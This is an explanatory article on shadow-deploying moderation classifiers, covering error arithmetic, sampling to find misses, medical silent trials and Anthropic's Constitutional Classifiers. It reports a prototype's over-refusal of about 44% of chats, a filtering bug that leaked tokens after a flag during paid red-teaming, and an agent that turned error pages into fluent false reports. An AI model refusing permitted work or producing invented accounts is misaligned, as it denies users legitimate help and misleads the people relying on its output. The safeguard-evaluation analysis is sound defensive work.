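# Shadow deployment of content classifiers and the use of their scores to prioritise human moderators

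## How automated scores and human moderators work together

Content moderation is the work of finding material that breaks an online service's rules and deciding what to do about it. The largest services have too much material for people to do this alone. Meta's *How technology detects violations* (2023) reports that Facebook and Instagram, which Meta owns, receive billions of new items a day and have thousands of people to review them. These people are moderators (companies often say "reviewers"), who decide whether an item breaks a policy. Most of the software they work with consists of classifiers, which are models or rules that score each item for how likely it is to break a given policy. A classifier can be as simple as a list of banned words or as complex as a large language model. The Oversight Board, an independent body that rules on disputed decisions by Meta, reports in *Content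 Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* (2024) that machines now make most moderation decisions.

Companies often run a new classifier silently on live traffic before letting it act, and they often use classifier scores to decide what moderators review first. AI companies use classifiers on chats much as platforms use them on posts. They classify a user's prompt or the model's reply, and may then block the answer, warn the user or ban the account.

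### From upload to decision

Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), published under the European Union's law on online platforms, describes three kinds of automated check. Rate limits restrict accounts that act so fast they are probably bots. Matching software compares an uploaded photo with material that Meta has already found to violate its policies, and exact or near-identical copies are usually removed. Classifiers can also detect violations that no one has catalogued before. One post may receive several scores because nudity, hate speech and fraud fall under different policies.

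A threshold is the score above which a system takes an action, and a company can set different thresholds for different actions. If a photo scores very high for nudity, the system removes it without human review. If it scores somewhat lower, the system may send it to a moderator or demote it, which means showing it to fewer people. If it scores low, it stays up. Removal and demotion are both forms of enforcement, a term for any action that affects a user.

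TikTok similarly removes videos automatically only when its systems are highly confident, and sends ambiguous ones to moderators, according to The Korea Times' *Inside TikTok's transparency center* (2026). The software can mistake a bottle of kombucha for alcohol, or a religious symbol for an extremist logo.

Anyone who sees the photo can report it, whatever its score, and the same Meta moderators review both reported posts and posts that software selected. Meta's *How review teams work* (2024) describes a queue for each moderator, with harder cases going to people who have the right language or subject knowledge. Some reports also carry legal weight under the EU law. Users sent about 654,000 notices of allegedly illegal content on Facebook in the first half of 2025. People reviewed all of them except duplicates, to which Meta applied the original human decision. The median time to a first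 action was 9.2 hours.

Software can also remove posts from the queue. According to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*, Meta uses large language models to do this when it is sure that a post breaks no rules, which leaves moderators more time for more likely violations.

Whether a classifier removes a post or sends it to a moderator matters a good deal to the person who posted it. In one of the Oversight Board's earliest cases, an Instagram user had shared a picture about the symptoms of breast cancer. Five of its eight photographs showed uncovered nipples, which Meta generally prohibits but allows for medical or educational purposes. A nudity classifier removed the picture even though "Breast Cancer" was written at the top in Portuguese. The Board advised Meta to improve its handling of text laid over images, and Meta did. Over 30 days in early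 2023, the change helped send moderators 2,500 items that the system would previously have removed. The software only had to flag these items as doubtful, without deciding whether they were educational.

### One million posts

Take a platform that receives 1,000,000 posts a day, of which 0.5%, or 5,000, break the rules. That share is the prevalence. A classifier flags any post that scores above its threshold. Suppose that it flags 80% of the violations and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless posts. The day's results are then:

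| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Posts that break the rules | 4,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Harmless posts | 9,950 | 985,050 | 995,000 |
| All posts | 13,950 | 986,050 | 1,000,000 |

Recall is the share of policy-breaking items that the classifier flags, here 4,000 of 5,000, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged items that break the policy, here 4,000 of 13,950, or about 29%. The flag rate is the share of all items that the classifier flags, here about 1.4%.

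So seven flags in ten are mistakes, even though the classifier catches four violations in five and leaves 99 harmless posts in 100 alone. The cause is the rarity of violations. Harmless posts outnumber them 199 to 1, and 1% of a very large group comes to more than 80% of a very small one. Write *p* for prevalence, *r* for recall and *f* for the share of harmless posts wrongly flagged (the false positive rate). Then:

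precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

If prevalence rose to 5% and the classifier did not change, it would flag 40,000 violations and 9,500 harmless posts, for a precision of 81%. At a prevalence of 0.05%, it would flag 400 violations and 9,995 harmless posts, for a precision of 4%. Precision therefore depends on both the classifier and the traffic it runs on, so a company cannot assume that the precision measured on a test set with many violations will apply to its live traffic.

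To reach 90% precision in the original example without losing recall, the classifier would have to wrongly flag no more than about 444 harmless posts a day, or roughly one in 2,240. It now wrongly flags one in 100.

Plain accuracy, the share of all posts that the classifier gets right, makes the difficulty hard to see. The classifier in the example is 98.9% accurate, but a program that flagged nothing would be 99.5% accurate. This has some practical importance because the European Commission lists "the accuracy and rate of error" of automated moderation among the things that platforms must report, and that wording alone does not rule out reporting plain accuracy.

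Whether 29% is a bad result depends on what the platform does with the flags. If it removed every flagged post, it would take down 9,950 harmless posts each day. But the same classifier is rather good at choosing which posts moderators should review. A moderator who reviewed random posts would find one violation in every 200, while one who reviewed flagged posts would find one in every three or four, or about 57 times as many violations for the same number of posts.

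The company can also move the threshold. A higher threshold usually raises precision, but the classifier flags less content, so recall falls or at best stays the same. Chowdhury argues in *Automated Content Moderation* that platforms have to choose between taking down innocuous content and failing to take down prohibited content, and better engineering does not remove the choice. Meta made this choice publicly in January 2025, when its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company's filters would "require much higher confidence before taking down content" (quoted in Kayyali, 2025, *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*). For less severe violations, Meta would wait for a user to report something, which shifts part of the detection work from classifiers to users.

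A score of 0.7 does not necessarily mean a 70% chance of a violation. Calibration adjusts scores so that about 70% of items scored 0.7 are violations. Developers often train a classifier on a set with a far higher share of violations than live traffic, because a random sample would contain too few to learn from. Scores calibrated on that set then overstate the chance of a violation in live traffic. Suppose that half of the training set breaks the rules and that the scores are well calibrated there. A post scored 0.8 has odds of 4 to 1 of being a violation. On live traffic, where harmless posts outnumber violations 199 to 1, Bayes' rule cuts those odds to 4 to 199, or a chance of about 2%. This makes the generous assumption that violations and harmless posts each look the same in both places. The correction doesn't change the order of the posts, so an uncalibrated classifier can still sort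 posts under a single policy. Poor calibration becomes a problem when a company compares scores from different classifiers or treats a score of 0.8 as an 80% chance of a violation.

### What the published figures count

In the EU, Meta removed 23.8 million items from Facebook in the first half of 2025 for breaking its content rules, and automation accounted for 19.3 million of those removals, or 81%. That share varied widely by policy, from 99% for spam and 94% for adult nudity to 49% for hateful conduct, 15% for bullying and harassment, and 11% for violence and incitement. Spam made up nearly half of all removals, and without it the automated share drops to 66%. People still make most removal decisions when a post's meaning depends on who is speaking to whom.

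TikTok operates at a larger scale and automates a higher share of its removals. IT-Online, citing the company's figures, reported that TikTok removed 184 million videos worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, about 0.5% of all uploads, and that automated systems removed 178 million of them. That implies about 400 million uploads a day, so the platform in the example is about one four-hundredth of TikTok's size. TikTok's 0.5% matches the example's prevalence, but this is only rough support for the assumption, because a removal rate includes harmless videos removed by mistake and excludes violations that TikTok missed.

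These totals also don't measure how much reviewing people do, because they include only removals and not the posts that moderators review and leave up. At 29% precision, moderators would leave up most of the flagged posts that reach them.

Published precision figures are much higher than 29%. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives a global average of around 91% for Facebook and 92% for Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. According to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*, TikTok reported that 97.6% of its automated enforcement decisions in the EU in the second half of 2025 were later confirmed as accurate. These figures are consistent with the arithmetic above because both measure enforcement, after high thresholds have filtered out the weaker flags. Meta's figure also includes moderators' decisions. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains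 that the company has people relabel a sample of the content it acted against, then calculates how much of it broke the rules.

A precision of 91% means that about one action in eleven was wrong. Meta also reports in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that wrongful removals make up less than 0.1% of all content produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. These figures can both be true because the second is a share of all content, including posts on which Meta took no action. With hundreds of billions of items a quarter, 0.1% would be hundreds of millions of mistakes, though Meta gives that percentage only as an upper limit. The number of mistakes can also grow while precision stays the same if Meta takes more action, as its *False Positive Volume* (2025) points out.

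In the example, prevalence is a share of posts, but Meta defines it as a share of views, estimated from samples that people label, and treats it as a measure of the harm it failed to prevent. Meta estimated the prevalence of adult nudity on Facebook at 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. The share of new uploads that break the same rule could be much higher, because posts that the system removes before anyone sees them add no views.

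Recall is the hardest of these quantities to find in company reports, and readers easily mistake it for the share of removed videos that were taken down before any user reported them. That share was 99.3% for TikTok, according to The Korea Times. It excludes violations that neither software nor users noticed, so a platform could publish 99% and still miss most of what breaks its rules.

### Silent models and ranked queues

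Shadow deployment means running a classifier on live traffic and recording what it would have done, without changing anything for users. In the example, engineers would learn within a day that the new model flags 13,950 posts, but someone would have to review those posts to find out which 4,000 are violations.

A ranked queue lists items awaiting moderators by automated score rather than time of arrival. Meta orders its queue by severity, virality and the likelihood of a violation. If moderators have time for only 5,000 of the 13,950 flagged posts, the ranking determines which 8,950 they don't review that day.

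A company often runs a model silently at first, then uses its scores to prioritise what moderators review, and later, if its errors are few enough, lets it act without them. The classifier in the example could be useful for prioritising review but unfit for automatic removal at its present threshold. While it is used to prioritise review, moderators' decisions let the company measure its precision directly, but they provide almost no information about the 1,000 violations a day that it never flags.

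## Running a classifier silently on live traffic

During a shadow deployment, a platform's software sends every new post to both the existing classifier and a new one. It handles the post according to the existing classifier's output and only logs the new classifier's score for a copy of the post. Engineers usually run the new classifier separately from the path the original post takes, so the person posting doesn't notice if it crashes or takes ten seconds to return a score.

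Each log entry contains the new classifier's score and version number, the action it would have taken, the action the existing system took, the language of the post, the time the classifier needed and what it cost to run. Staff can use the scores to work out later how many posts a different threshold would have flagged. Recording the language helps them find languages in which the classifier fails despite a good average. They need to know the running time in advance because the classifier will delay posts once it can block them. The version number lets them separate the results if engineers change the model during the test. Medical researchers run similar tests on clinical AI, and *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* recommends using a locked model, meaning one that nobody changes during the test.

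Staff then study the posts on which the two classifiers disagree. Take the platform with a million posts a day, where the new classifier flags 13,950, and suppose that the existing one flags 12,000:

| | New classifier flags | New classifier does not flag |
|---|---:|---:|
| Existing classifier flags | 9,000 | 3,000 |
| Existing classifier does not flag | 4,950 | 983,050 |

If the company only wants to know which classifier to use, it can ignore the 9,000 posts that both flag, because they would be handled the same way with either one. Suppose people label the 7,950 posts on which the classifiers disagree, and find 1,500 violations among those that only the new classifier flags and 300 among those that only the existing one flags. Switching would then catch 1,200 more violations a day and wrongly flag 750 more harmless posts. This comparison doesn't require labels for the other 992,050 posts,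 but people would need to label a sample of unflagged posts to estimate how many violations both classifiers miss.

### Stored traffic and log-only rules

A company can also test a classifier by replay, running it on posts or chats from its archives. Engineers can run a month of traffic through it in an afternoon, give two versions of a model exactly the same items, and look up what happened to each item afterwards. *A protocol for retrospective evaluation of potential patient-level harms* describes a similar plan at two Dutch hospitals to check an algorithm that advises doctors on blood cultures, which are laboratory tests for infection. The hospitals will estimate how many patients its errors could have harmed, and how badly, before deciding whether to use it. A platform could also grade its disagreements by potential harm, since a missed death threat is worse than a missed advertisement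 for fake watches.

Archives are an imperfect copy of live traffic, though. They may lack posts that users or the existing system deleted, and a link that led to a scam in March may lead nowhere in June. Replaying them also reveals little about delays under a full load. A chatbot's stored replies came from an older model, and the newer one might have answered differently.

Wikipedia's volunteers use a simpler kind of silent test on live edits. They write edit filters, rules that the site's software checks whenever someone tries to save a change. A filter can block the edit, warn the editor, attach a tag or only record the match. Wikipedia's guideline advises volunteers to let a new filter only record matches until they have checked a good number of logged edits, except in urgent cases. Tagging is not silent because other editors can see the tags, such as the one that a filter adds when new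 users change archived discussions.

A log-only filter needs no second system, since volunteers leave its action setting empty. A full shadow deployment takes more work because it includes everything that would run after launch, at full traffic volume.

### A month of Claude traffic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, has published figures from a full shadow deployment. Its Constitutional Classifiers block chats that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples, which a language model generates from a written list of permitted and forbidden content called a constitution. For example, explaining high-school chemistry is permitted and acquiring restricted chemicals is forbidden.

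*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a two-stage version. The first stage is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers that Claude produces internally while it writes. Claude computes those numbers anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation and can check every exchange. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate language model also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores, giving slightly more weight to the probe's.

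Anthropic ran this system in shadow on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries. Per million queries, that is about 55,000 sent to the second stage and 500 flagged, so the system cleared roughly 99% of what the probe passed on.

The 5.5% matters mainly for cost. Nearly all the expense of such a system lies in its second stage, so the total depends on how often the probe flags what ordinary users write. Engineers can't measure that rate on a test set full of dangerous chemistry questions. At 5.5%, Cunningham and colleagues put the cost at about one-eighth that of their previous two-stage design, in which a small language model screened everything and passed on about 10%. It was about one-fortieth the cost of running a single larger classifier on every exchange.

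Using two stages also limits what engineers can learn from the log. They can work out what would have happened if the probe had passed on less traffic, but not if it had passed on more, because the second stage never scored the 94.5% of traffic that the probe didn't pass on.

The 0.05% is a flag rate, not a false positive rate. If 400 of the 500 flagged queries really asked for help with weapons, the system would have wrongly flagged 100 harmless queries in a million, giving a false positive rate of 0.01% and a precision of 80%. If only 5 did, the false positive rate would be almost 0.05% and the precision 1%. The log would be the same in both cases. A low flag rate also isn't evidence of good recall.

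Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the company's summary for general readers, blurs this distinction. It gives 0.05% as the refusal rate "on harmless queries", while the paper defines the figure as a share of all queries. The summary would be right only if nearly every flag was a mistake. Still, a company worried about annoying its users can treat 0.05%, or one query in 2,000, as a ceiling on the share of harmless queries flagged. When dangerous queries are rare, that share can't be much higher than the overall flag rate.

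### Where the 0.38% came from

Both publications compare the 0.05% with 0.38% for the first Constitutional Classifiers, a change that Anthropic's summary describes as an 87% drop. The older figure comes from *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). In a random sample of 5,000 stored conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, adding the classifiers raised the share of refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations.

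Treated as a simple count, 19 in 5,000 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.2% to 0.6%. The sample was therefore large enough to show that this system refused much more than 0.05%, but it would have been far too small to measure a rate of 0.05%. At that rate, a sample of 5,000 contains 2.5 flagged conversations on average. About one such sample in twelve would contain none, and about one in nine would contain at least five, which would suggest a rate at least twice the true one. If engineers found three, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.01% to 0.18%. Measuring a rate of 0.05% to within a tenth of its value takes nearly 400 flags, or about 770,000 queries. A shadow run on a busy service can collect that many, and counting flags requires no human labelling.

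The two figures also measure different things. Sharma and colleagues counted conversations, while Cunningham and colleagues counted queries, and a conversation may contain dozens of queries. Counting queries makes the newer figure look better. But the newer figure is a flag rate, which can look worse because it can include queries that Claude would have declined without the classifier, whereas the older 0.38 points are only refusals beyond those Claude would have made anyway. The older classifiers also covered only chemical weapons. A version with a different constitution refused about 1.74% of Claude.ai traffic, and an early prototype, which Anthropic had tuned to be as hard as possible to get past, refused about 44%.

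The comparison that Cunningham and colleagues make between their own systems gives a quite different picture:

| System | Queries refused | Added computing cost (last generation = 100) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Last generation: separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 0.038% | 150 |
| Earlier two-stage design | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system with probe | 0.050% | 3.5 |

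The 87% figure is a misleading measure of progress. The final system's refusal rate is about a third lower than 0.073%, but at least 30% higher than that of either intermediate system. Its large gain is in cost. It was also the hardest system to get past in Anthropic's tests, so a few more refusals may well have been worthwhile.

Even this table needs some caution. According to the paper's appendix, its refusal rates come from the first week after each system's deployment, which is hard to reconcile with a month-long shadow run for the final system. The rates also come from different weeks, when people may have asked Claude different things.

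The table gives some evidence of how far refusal rates on stored and live traffic can diverge. Anthropic set the thresholds of the first two systems so that each would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. On Claude's own traffic, one refused 0.073% and the other 0.038%, a difference of almost a factor of two.

### What changes once the classifier can act

A classifier that flags 500 queries per million in a shadow run may not refuse 500 per million once enforcement begins, because a refusal can change the rest of the conversation. In a shadow run, a chemistry student whose harmless question trips the classifier gets an answer and moves on. Under enforcement, she gets a refusal. She may then rephrase the question twice and trip the classifier both times, which produces three mistaken refusals where the shadow run recorded one mistaken flag, or she may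 give up and use another service. Blocking can also lower the count by ending a long conversation at the first flagged message, where a silent classifier could have flagged several.

Clinical researchers make the same distinction. *TRIAGE* treats silent running as a way to detect changes in the patients or in the model's calibration. Testing whether doctors make better decisions with the model's advice requires a trial in which they receive it. Such a trial can also reveal alert fatigue, where doctors ignore warnings because there are too many, and automation bias, where they follow the model even when their own evidence contradicts it.

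Adversaries are a harder problem because they adapt deliberately. A silent classifier gives them no feedback, since it doesn't change how their attempts are treated, so the traffic it flags comes from people who have had no reason yet to adapt to it. Anthropic dealt with this by paying outsiders to attack the system with blocking turned on. They spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts and found one serious weakness. The shadow run and the paid attacks test different things, so a good result in one is no reason to skip the other.

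Shadow testing also can't fully cover posts that the existing system removes first. Suppose it deletes 2,000 posts a day at upload. If engineers copy posts to the new classifier after that step, the log will omit those 2,000 and the flag rate will look too low. When the company retires the old system, the new classifier will suddenly start receiving them. Copying posts before the deletion solves that problem, but the company still can't observe how many people would have viewed or reported the deleted posts, so it can only guess how much harm the new classifier would prevent on its own.

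Claude's training has a similar effect, because the classifiers have less to flag when Claude itself declines a dangerous request. The 0.05% therefore applies to these classifiers running with Sonnet 4.5, and they might flag more with a model that declined less often.

A silent run also doesn't test the code that blocks replies. In the paid tests that Sharma and colleagues describe, the early prototype's classifier correctly flagged one participant's replies, but a programming error let up to 128 more tokens (words or pieces of words) through after the flag, so the participant seemed to have beaten the prototype completely. A shadow log would have recorded those flags as successes. Engineers can find faults like this only by turning blocking on, even if just for test accounts.

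### Silent trials in medicine

Hospitals have a longer published record of this kind of test than AI companies do. In a silent trial, a model makes predictions about real patients as they arrive, but the doctors treating them do not see those predictions. *Artificial Intelligence, in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) lists several uses for silent trials besides measuring accuracy, including choosing thresholds and finding out whether the tool fits into the working day.

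*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a Toronto model that did well in the laboratory but failed in the clinic. The model used ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys to predict which children would need surgery for a blockage. On images held back from the original data, it had an AUROC of 0.90, meaning a 90% chance of scoring a randomly chosen blocked kidney higher than a randomly chosen unblocked one. In a silent trial from August to December 2020, its AUROC fell to 0.50, no better than chance. At its chosen threshold, the model marked all 523 kidneys as blocked, although 387 were not.

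The team first suspected a change in the patients, who were younger than before and had more blockages on the right side. Adjusting for age and side raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format. The original images were JPEGs and many of the new ones were PNGs, which the software had processed differently. When the team converted the new images to JPEGs, the AUROC rose to about 0.85. They then retrained the model on both sets of images, and it reached about 0.91 in a second silent trial with 711 kidneys.

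This is a single small study, and content classifiers handle far more varied material. But the fault was an ordinary one that any platform handling uploaded photos could have. Replaying the original files through the model would not have revealed it, because they were all in the format the model was designed for.

Medicine has no settled standard for silent trials. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) describes a review that found large differences in how researchers conduct these trials and what they measure. Some trials used measures with no clinical value, and others gave no details of how the model performed in a clinical setting. Melissa McCradden, a co-author of the review who leads a project to write guidelines, wants silent trials to be mandatory before hospitals adopt AI tools.

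### When a silent model finds serious harm

A silent classifier might give a very high score to a post that threatens to kill a named person and that the existing system has missed. If no one read the log entry for a week, the company would be uncomfortable defending a test in which its own software flagged the threat and no one acted.

Medical researchers have two answers to this. The first is that a silent trial takes nothing away from anyone. In Toronto, the doctors assessed and treated every child exactly as they would have without the model, and Kwong and colleagues call the setting a "minimal risk environment". The second is that nobody yet knows whether the model's warnings are any good. If the Toronto doctors had acted on them, they would have treated 387 unblocked kidneys as blocked. Anthropic's early prototype would likewise have refused nearly half of all chats on Claude.ai.

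The second answer applies fully to content moderation, but the first is weaker there. A doctor examined every child in the Toronto trial, whereas no moderator looks at most posts on a large platform. In the example above, the new classifier found 1,500 violations a day that the existing one did not flag. Moderators would not normally review those posts unless a user reported them.

There is also less reason to keep people from acting on the scores on a platform. Kwong and colleagues judged their model by whether each child went on to have surgery. A surgeon who knew the prediction might have operated because of it, which would have made the model appear right. A death threat, by contrast, breaks the policy whether or not anyone removes it. A moderator can confirm the threat and take the post down without changing its label or affecting the measurement of precision. The company loses only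 a little information, such as how many users would have reported the post had it stayed up.

While the classifier runs silently, staff can still act on violations they find in its log. When reviewers confirm a serious violation, they should pass it to the ordinary enforcement team, which can act on the human decision, and mark the log entry so that later comparisons can account for it. This doesn't help with threats that nobody reads in time, so for the most serious policies, a company could have people check the highest scores on the same day. It could hardly check everything that quickly, because 3,450 of the 4,950 posts that only the new classifier flags each day are harmless.

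Acting on the log also weakens the claim that the test affects nobody, and so weakens the case for running it without telling users. *Ethical standards for AI clinical trials* argues that patients should at least be told when a trial uses their data and may influence clinical decisions, even if the trial is low-risk enough to need no formal consent. A run in which staff may read a flagged chat and suspend the account comes much closer to meeting both conditions than a purely silent run, which doesn't influence decisions about users.

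## Measuring errors while the model takes no action

A shadow log records what a classifier would have done with each post, but not whether it would have been right. The easiest check is to compare the log with decisions moderators have already made about the same posts. But those decisions exist only for posts that the old classifier or a user flagged for review, so they are a poor test of a new classifier.

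The earlier comparison of two classifiers gives an idea of how poor an estimate from reviewed posts alone can be. Suppose that moderators review only the 12,000 posts a day that the existing classifier flags. They find 2,800 violations, and the new classifier also flags 2,500 of these. The platform receives 5,000 violations a day in total, of which the new classifier flags 4,000.

| | Existing classifier | New classifier |
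|---|---:|---:|
| Recall among posts that moderators reviewed | 100% | 89% |
| Recall among all posts | 56% | 80% |

Engineers who calculate recall from moderators' decisions will overestimate it for both classifiers and rank the worse one higher, because nobody reviewed the violations that the existing classifier missed. If they count every unreviewed post as harmless, they will treat the 1,500 violations that only the new classifier finds as mistakes and calculate its precision as 18% instead of 29%.

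Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) sets out the standard example, which is bail. A court would like to predict whether a defendant will fail to appear for trial, but if the judge detains him, no one finds out whether he would have appeared. Lenders have the same problem with applicants they turn down. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) concludes that nobody can assess the accuracy of either people or machines on the unlabelled cases.

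A refused loan has no repayment record, but an unreviewed post usually still exists, so a content platform can pay someone to read it. The platform can't safely assume instead that unreviewed posts resemble reviewed ones with the same score. A girl who reports a classmate's post may know that the nickname in it refers to her, information the classifier lacks, so reported posts are probably violations more often than their scores suggest. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) treats such private knowledge as a problem in addition to the missing labels, and *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) offers a range of possible error rates where the data can't support a single figure.

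*Human-in-the-loop ML systems for platform integrity* (Desai, 2022) suggests labelling samples of the posts that both classifiers flag and of those that only the new one flags. This would reveal the 2,500 shared catches and the 1,500 new ones, but not the 700 violations that both miss. Engineers can't infer that number from the 89% either, because classifiers tend to miss the same difficult posts. If the new classifier caught 89% of all violations, it would miss about 480 a day, which is less than half the true number.

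### Labelling a sample of the would-be flags

Precision is fairly easy to measure. The company draws a random sample from the 13,950 posts that the new classifier would have flagged and asks people to label them. With 1,000 labels, the estimate will usually fall within three percentage points of the true 29%. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) call the task "qualitatively difficult but statistically simple", because the sampling is straightforward but people may struggle to decide which posts break the rules.

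Staff have to draw the sample at random from all the flagged posts. If they label only the highest-scoring posts, they will overestimate precision at the chosen threshold. A random sample also lets them estimate precision at any higher threshold, by ignoring the labelled posts that score below it. To estimate precision at a lower threshold, they would have to label more posts.

Collecting the labels can be quick. *Shadow mode deployments*, by Neal Lathia, describes a test of text classifiers that chose automated answers to customers' messages. His team had trained them on old conversations with unreliable tags and wanted to check them on recent ones before turning them on. In shadow mode, the system logged each decision but sent the customer nothing. It also created tasks in the company's internal software for staff to judge whether a sample of the decisions were right. Within days, the team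 had figures for precision and recall.

A platform could copy this method to measure precision. It would help to hide the classifier's decision from the labellers and mix in some unflagged posts, so that they can't assume every post they receive was flagged. Measuring recall within days is less realistic, because violations are so rare among unflagged posts. If one customer message in ten calls for a particular answer, 1,000 random messages contain about 100 examples, whereas 1,000 random unflagged posts on the example platform contain about one violation.

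### Finding what the classifier missed

The 986,050 unflagged posts hold 1,000 violations. If people label a random 7,000 of them, they will find about seven, and each of those stands for about 141 posts. Finding five would suggest 704 misses, while finding nine would suggest 1,268. The standard error, which measures how far such an estimate typically lands from the truth, is

*N* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = 986,050 × √(0.001014 × 0.998986 / 7,000) ≈ 375

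where *N* is the number of unflagged posts, *p* the share that are violations and *n* the number labelled. A 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 265 to 1,735 misses. Recall could then be anywhere from 70% to 94%, which is a disappointing return on 7,000 labels.

The classifier's own scores can improve on this, because its misses tend to cluster just below the threshold. Suppose that the 50,000 posts in that band hold 800 of the misses, and the other 936,050 hold only 200. People label 2,000 posts from the band and 5,000 from the rest:

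| Scores | Posts | Misses | Labels | Misses found on average | Posts each label represents | Variance of estimate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Just below the threshold | 50,000 | 800 | 2,000 | 32 | 25 | 19,680 |
| Lower | 936,050 | 200 | 5,000 | 1.07 | 187.2 | 37,434 |

A post near the threshold had a 1 in 25 chance of selection, while a lower-scoring post had a chance of about 1 in 187. Staff therefore can't just add up the violations they find. They have to count each label as the inverse of its chance of selection:

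estimated misses = Σ *yᵢ* / *πᵢ*

Here *yᵢ* is 1 if labelled post *i* is a violation and 0 if it is not, and *πᵢ* is the probability that the post was sampled. If people find 32 violations near the threshold and one below on a given day, the estimate is 32 × 25 + 1 × 187 = 987 misses. The average estimate over many such samples would be 1,000.

The two variances add up to 57,114, and the square root of that sum gives a standard error of about 239. The interval for recall narrows to between 73% and 88%. A purely random sample would need about 17,200 labels to give an interval as narrow.

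Moving even more of the labels to posts near the threshold, where most of the misses are, would make the estimate less precise. The lower scores hold only a fifth of the misses but account for two-thirds of the variance, because each violation found there represents 187 posts. About one sample in three from the lower scores will contain no violations. If people labelled 5,000 posts near the threshold and 2,000 with lower scores, the standard error would rise to about 319.

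Wei and colleagues tested this kind of sampling on 1.7 million comments from news sites, using a crude keyword filter as the moderation system. The filter was nearly 95% accurate but caught only 33% of the toxic comments. At best, sampling by score needed half as many labels as random sampling to estimate what the filter had missed, but badly chosen score bands did not reduce the number needed. If the classifier that sorts posts into bands is poor, the estimate is less precise. Even a poor or unfair classifier can't bias the estimate, though, because people supply the labels and the weights correct for the uneven sampling.

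Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, uses the same principle every day to measure prevalence. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that draws posts with a probability proportional to

views × (risk score + a small constant)

and then divides by that probability when it computes the share of views that went to violations. The constant gives even the lowest-scoring posts some chance of selection. Compared with sampling by views alone, adding the risk score made violations 6 to 11 times as common in the samples. A company could measure recall in much the same way by drawing its sample from the posts that a classifier left alone.

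Dobi and colleagues also simulated a decline in score quality. A severe decline widened the confidence interval by 63%, but the estimate stayed close to the true value. Relying too heavily on the scores widened the interval more. When the sampling used the fourth power of the score, violations made up 20% of the sample, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score, because a few low-scoring posts had such large weights that they largely determined the estimate.

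### What a clean run proves

Sometimes the test finds no errors. If a classifier's true error rate is *p*, the chance of no errors in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so statisticians take 3/*n* as the 95% upper bound on the error rate.

On a large platform this bound is rather weak. If people label 3,000 random harmless posts and the classifier flags none of them, its false positive rate is probably below 0.1%. With 995,000 harmless posts a day, that still allows up to 995 wrong flags a day. The 90% precision discussed earlier required no more than about one wrong flag in 2,240 harmless posts, and supporting that claim would take 6,720 labelled harmless posts with no wrong flags. Similarly for misses, if the 5,000 low-scoring posts in the sample contained no violations, there could still be about 560 among all 936,050 low-scoring posts.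 Meta has this problem with types of violation that people rarely see, and for those it publishes only an upper limit on prevalence.

Wu (2026), in *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, reports a clean shadow run in unusual detail. Wu, an independent researcher, operates an AI agent that writes daily digests. The agent sometimes turned an internal error into fluent, believable text, and once turned an error page into an analysis of a "platform crisis". To catch this fault, Wu built software that checked each day's output for signs of it, such as stray error codes or repeated filler, and passed anything suspicious to a language model for a second opinion.

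The software raised a false alarm on its first day in production. Its rule against repeated filler flagged star ratings, which about ten of the agent's sources used legitimately. Wu fixed the rule the same day, and the official shadow period began after that. It ran for 26 days, from 30 June to 25 July 2026, with no alarms.

By the 3/*n* rule, 26 clean days put the upper bound on the chance of a daily false alarm at about 11%, or one every nine days. This assumes that the days were independent, which they weren't. The star-rating fault would have recurred every day, because the same sources kept publishing in the same format. Twenty-six days of similar material may test the same few things 26 times, so Wu probably learned more from the fault on the first day than from the quiet weeks that followed. Likewise, a platform can't count a spam campaign that posts one message 10,000 times as 10,000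 trials.

The 26 days also provided no evidence that the software could catch anything. Under criteria that Wu had fixed before reading the log, a clean run was enough to justify switching the alarms on. None went off in the next 12 observed days either. Wu reports the precision for that period as undefined, because precision is the share of flags that are correct and there were none. In tests on stored examples, the rules caught all six known faults they were designed around and none of four new kinds. The lack of alarms could therefore mean that no faults occurred or that the software failed to detect them.

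The log was also unreliable. For about two months, Wu's automated tests had been adding roughly three invented failures a day to the production record. Wu discovered this only when collecting the data to decide whether to switch the alarms on. Sending known violations through a silent classifier is a sensible way to check that it works at all, but a platform that does this needs to mark them in the log so that they are not mistaken for real cases.

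### Moderators who disagree

All these calculations treat the label as the right answer, but two moderators may label the same post differently. Raw agreement is a bad measure of how consistently they identify violations when violations are rare. If two moderators label the same 1,000 unflagged posts and each marks a different post as a violation, they agree on 99.8% of the posts but on neither violation.

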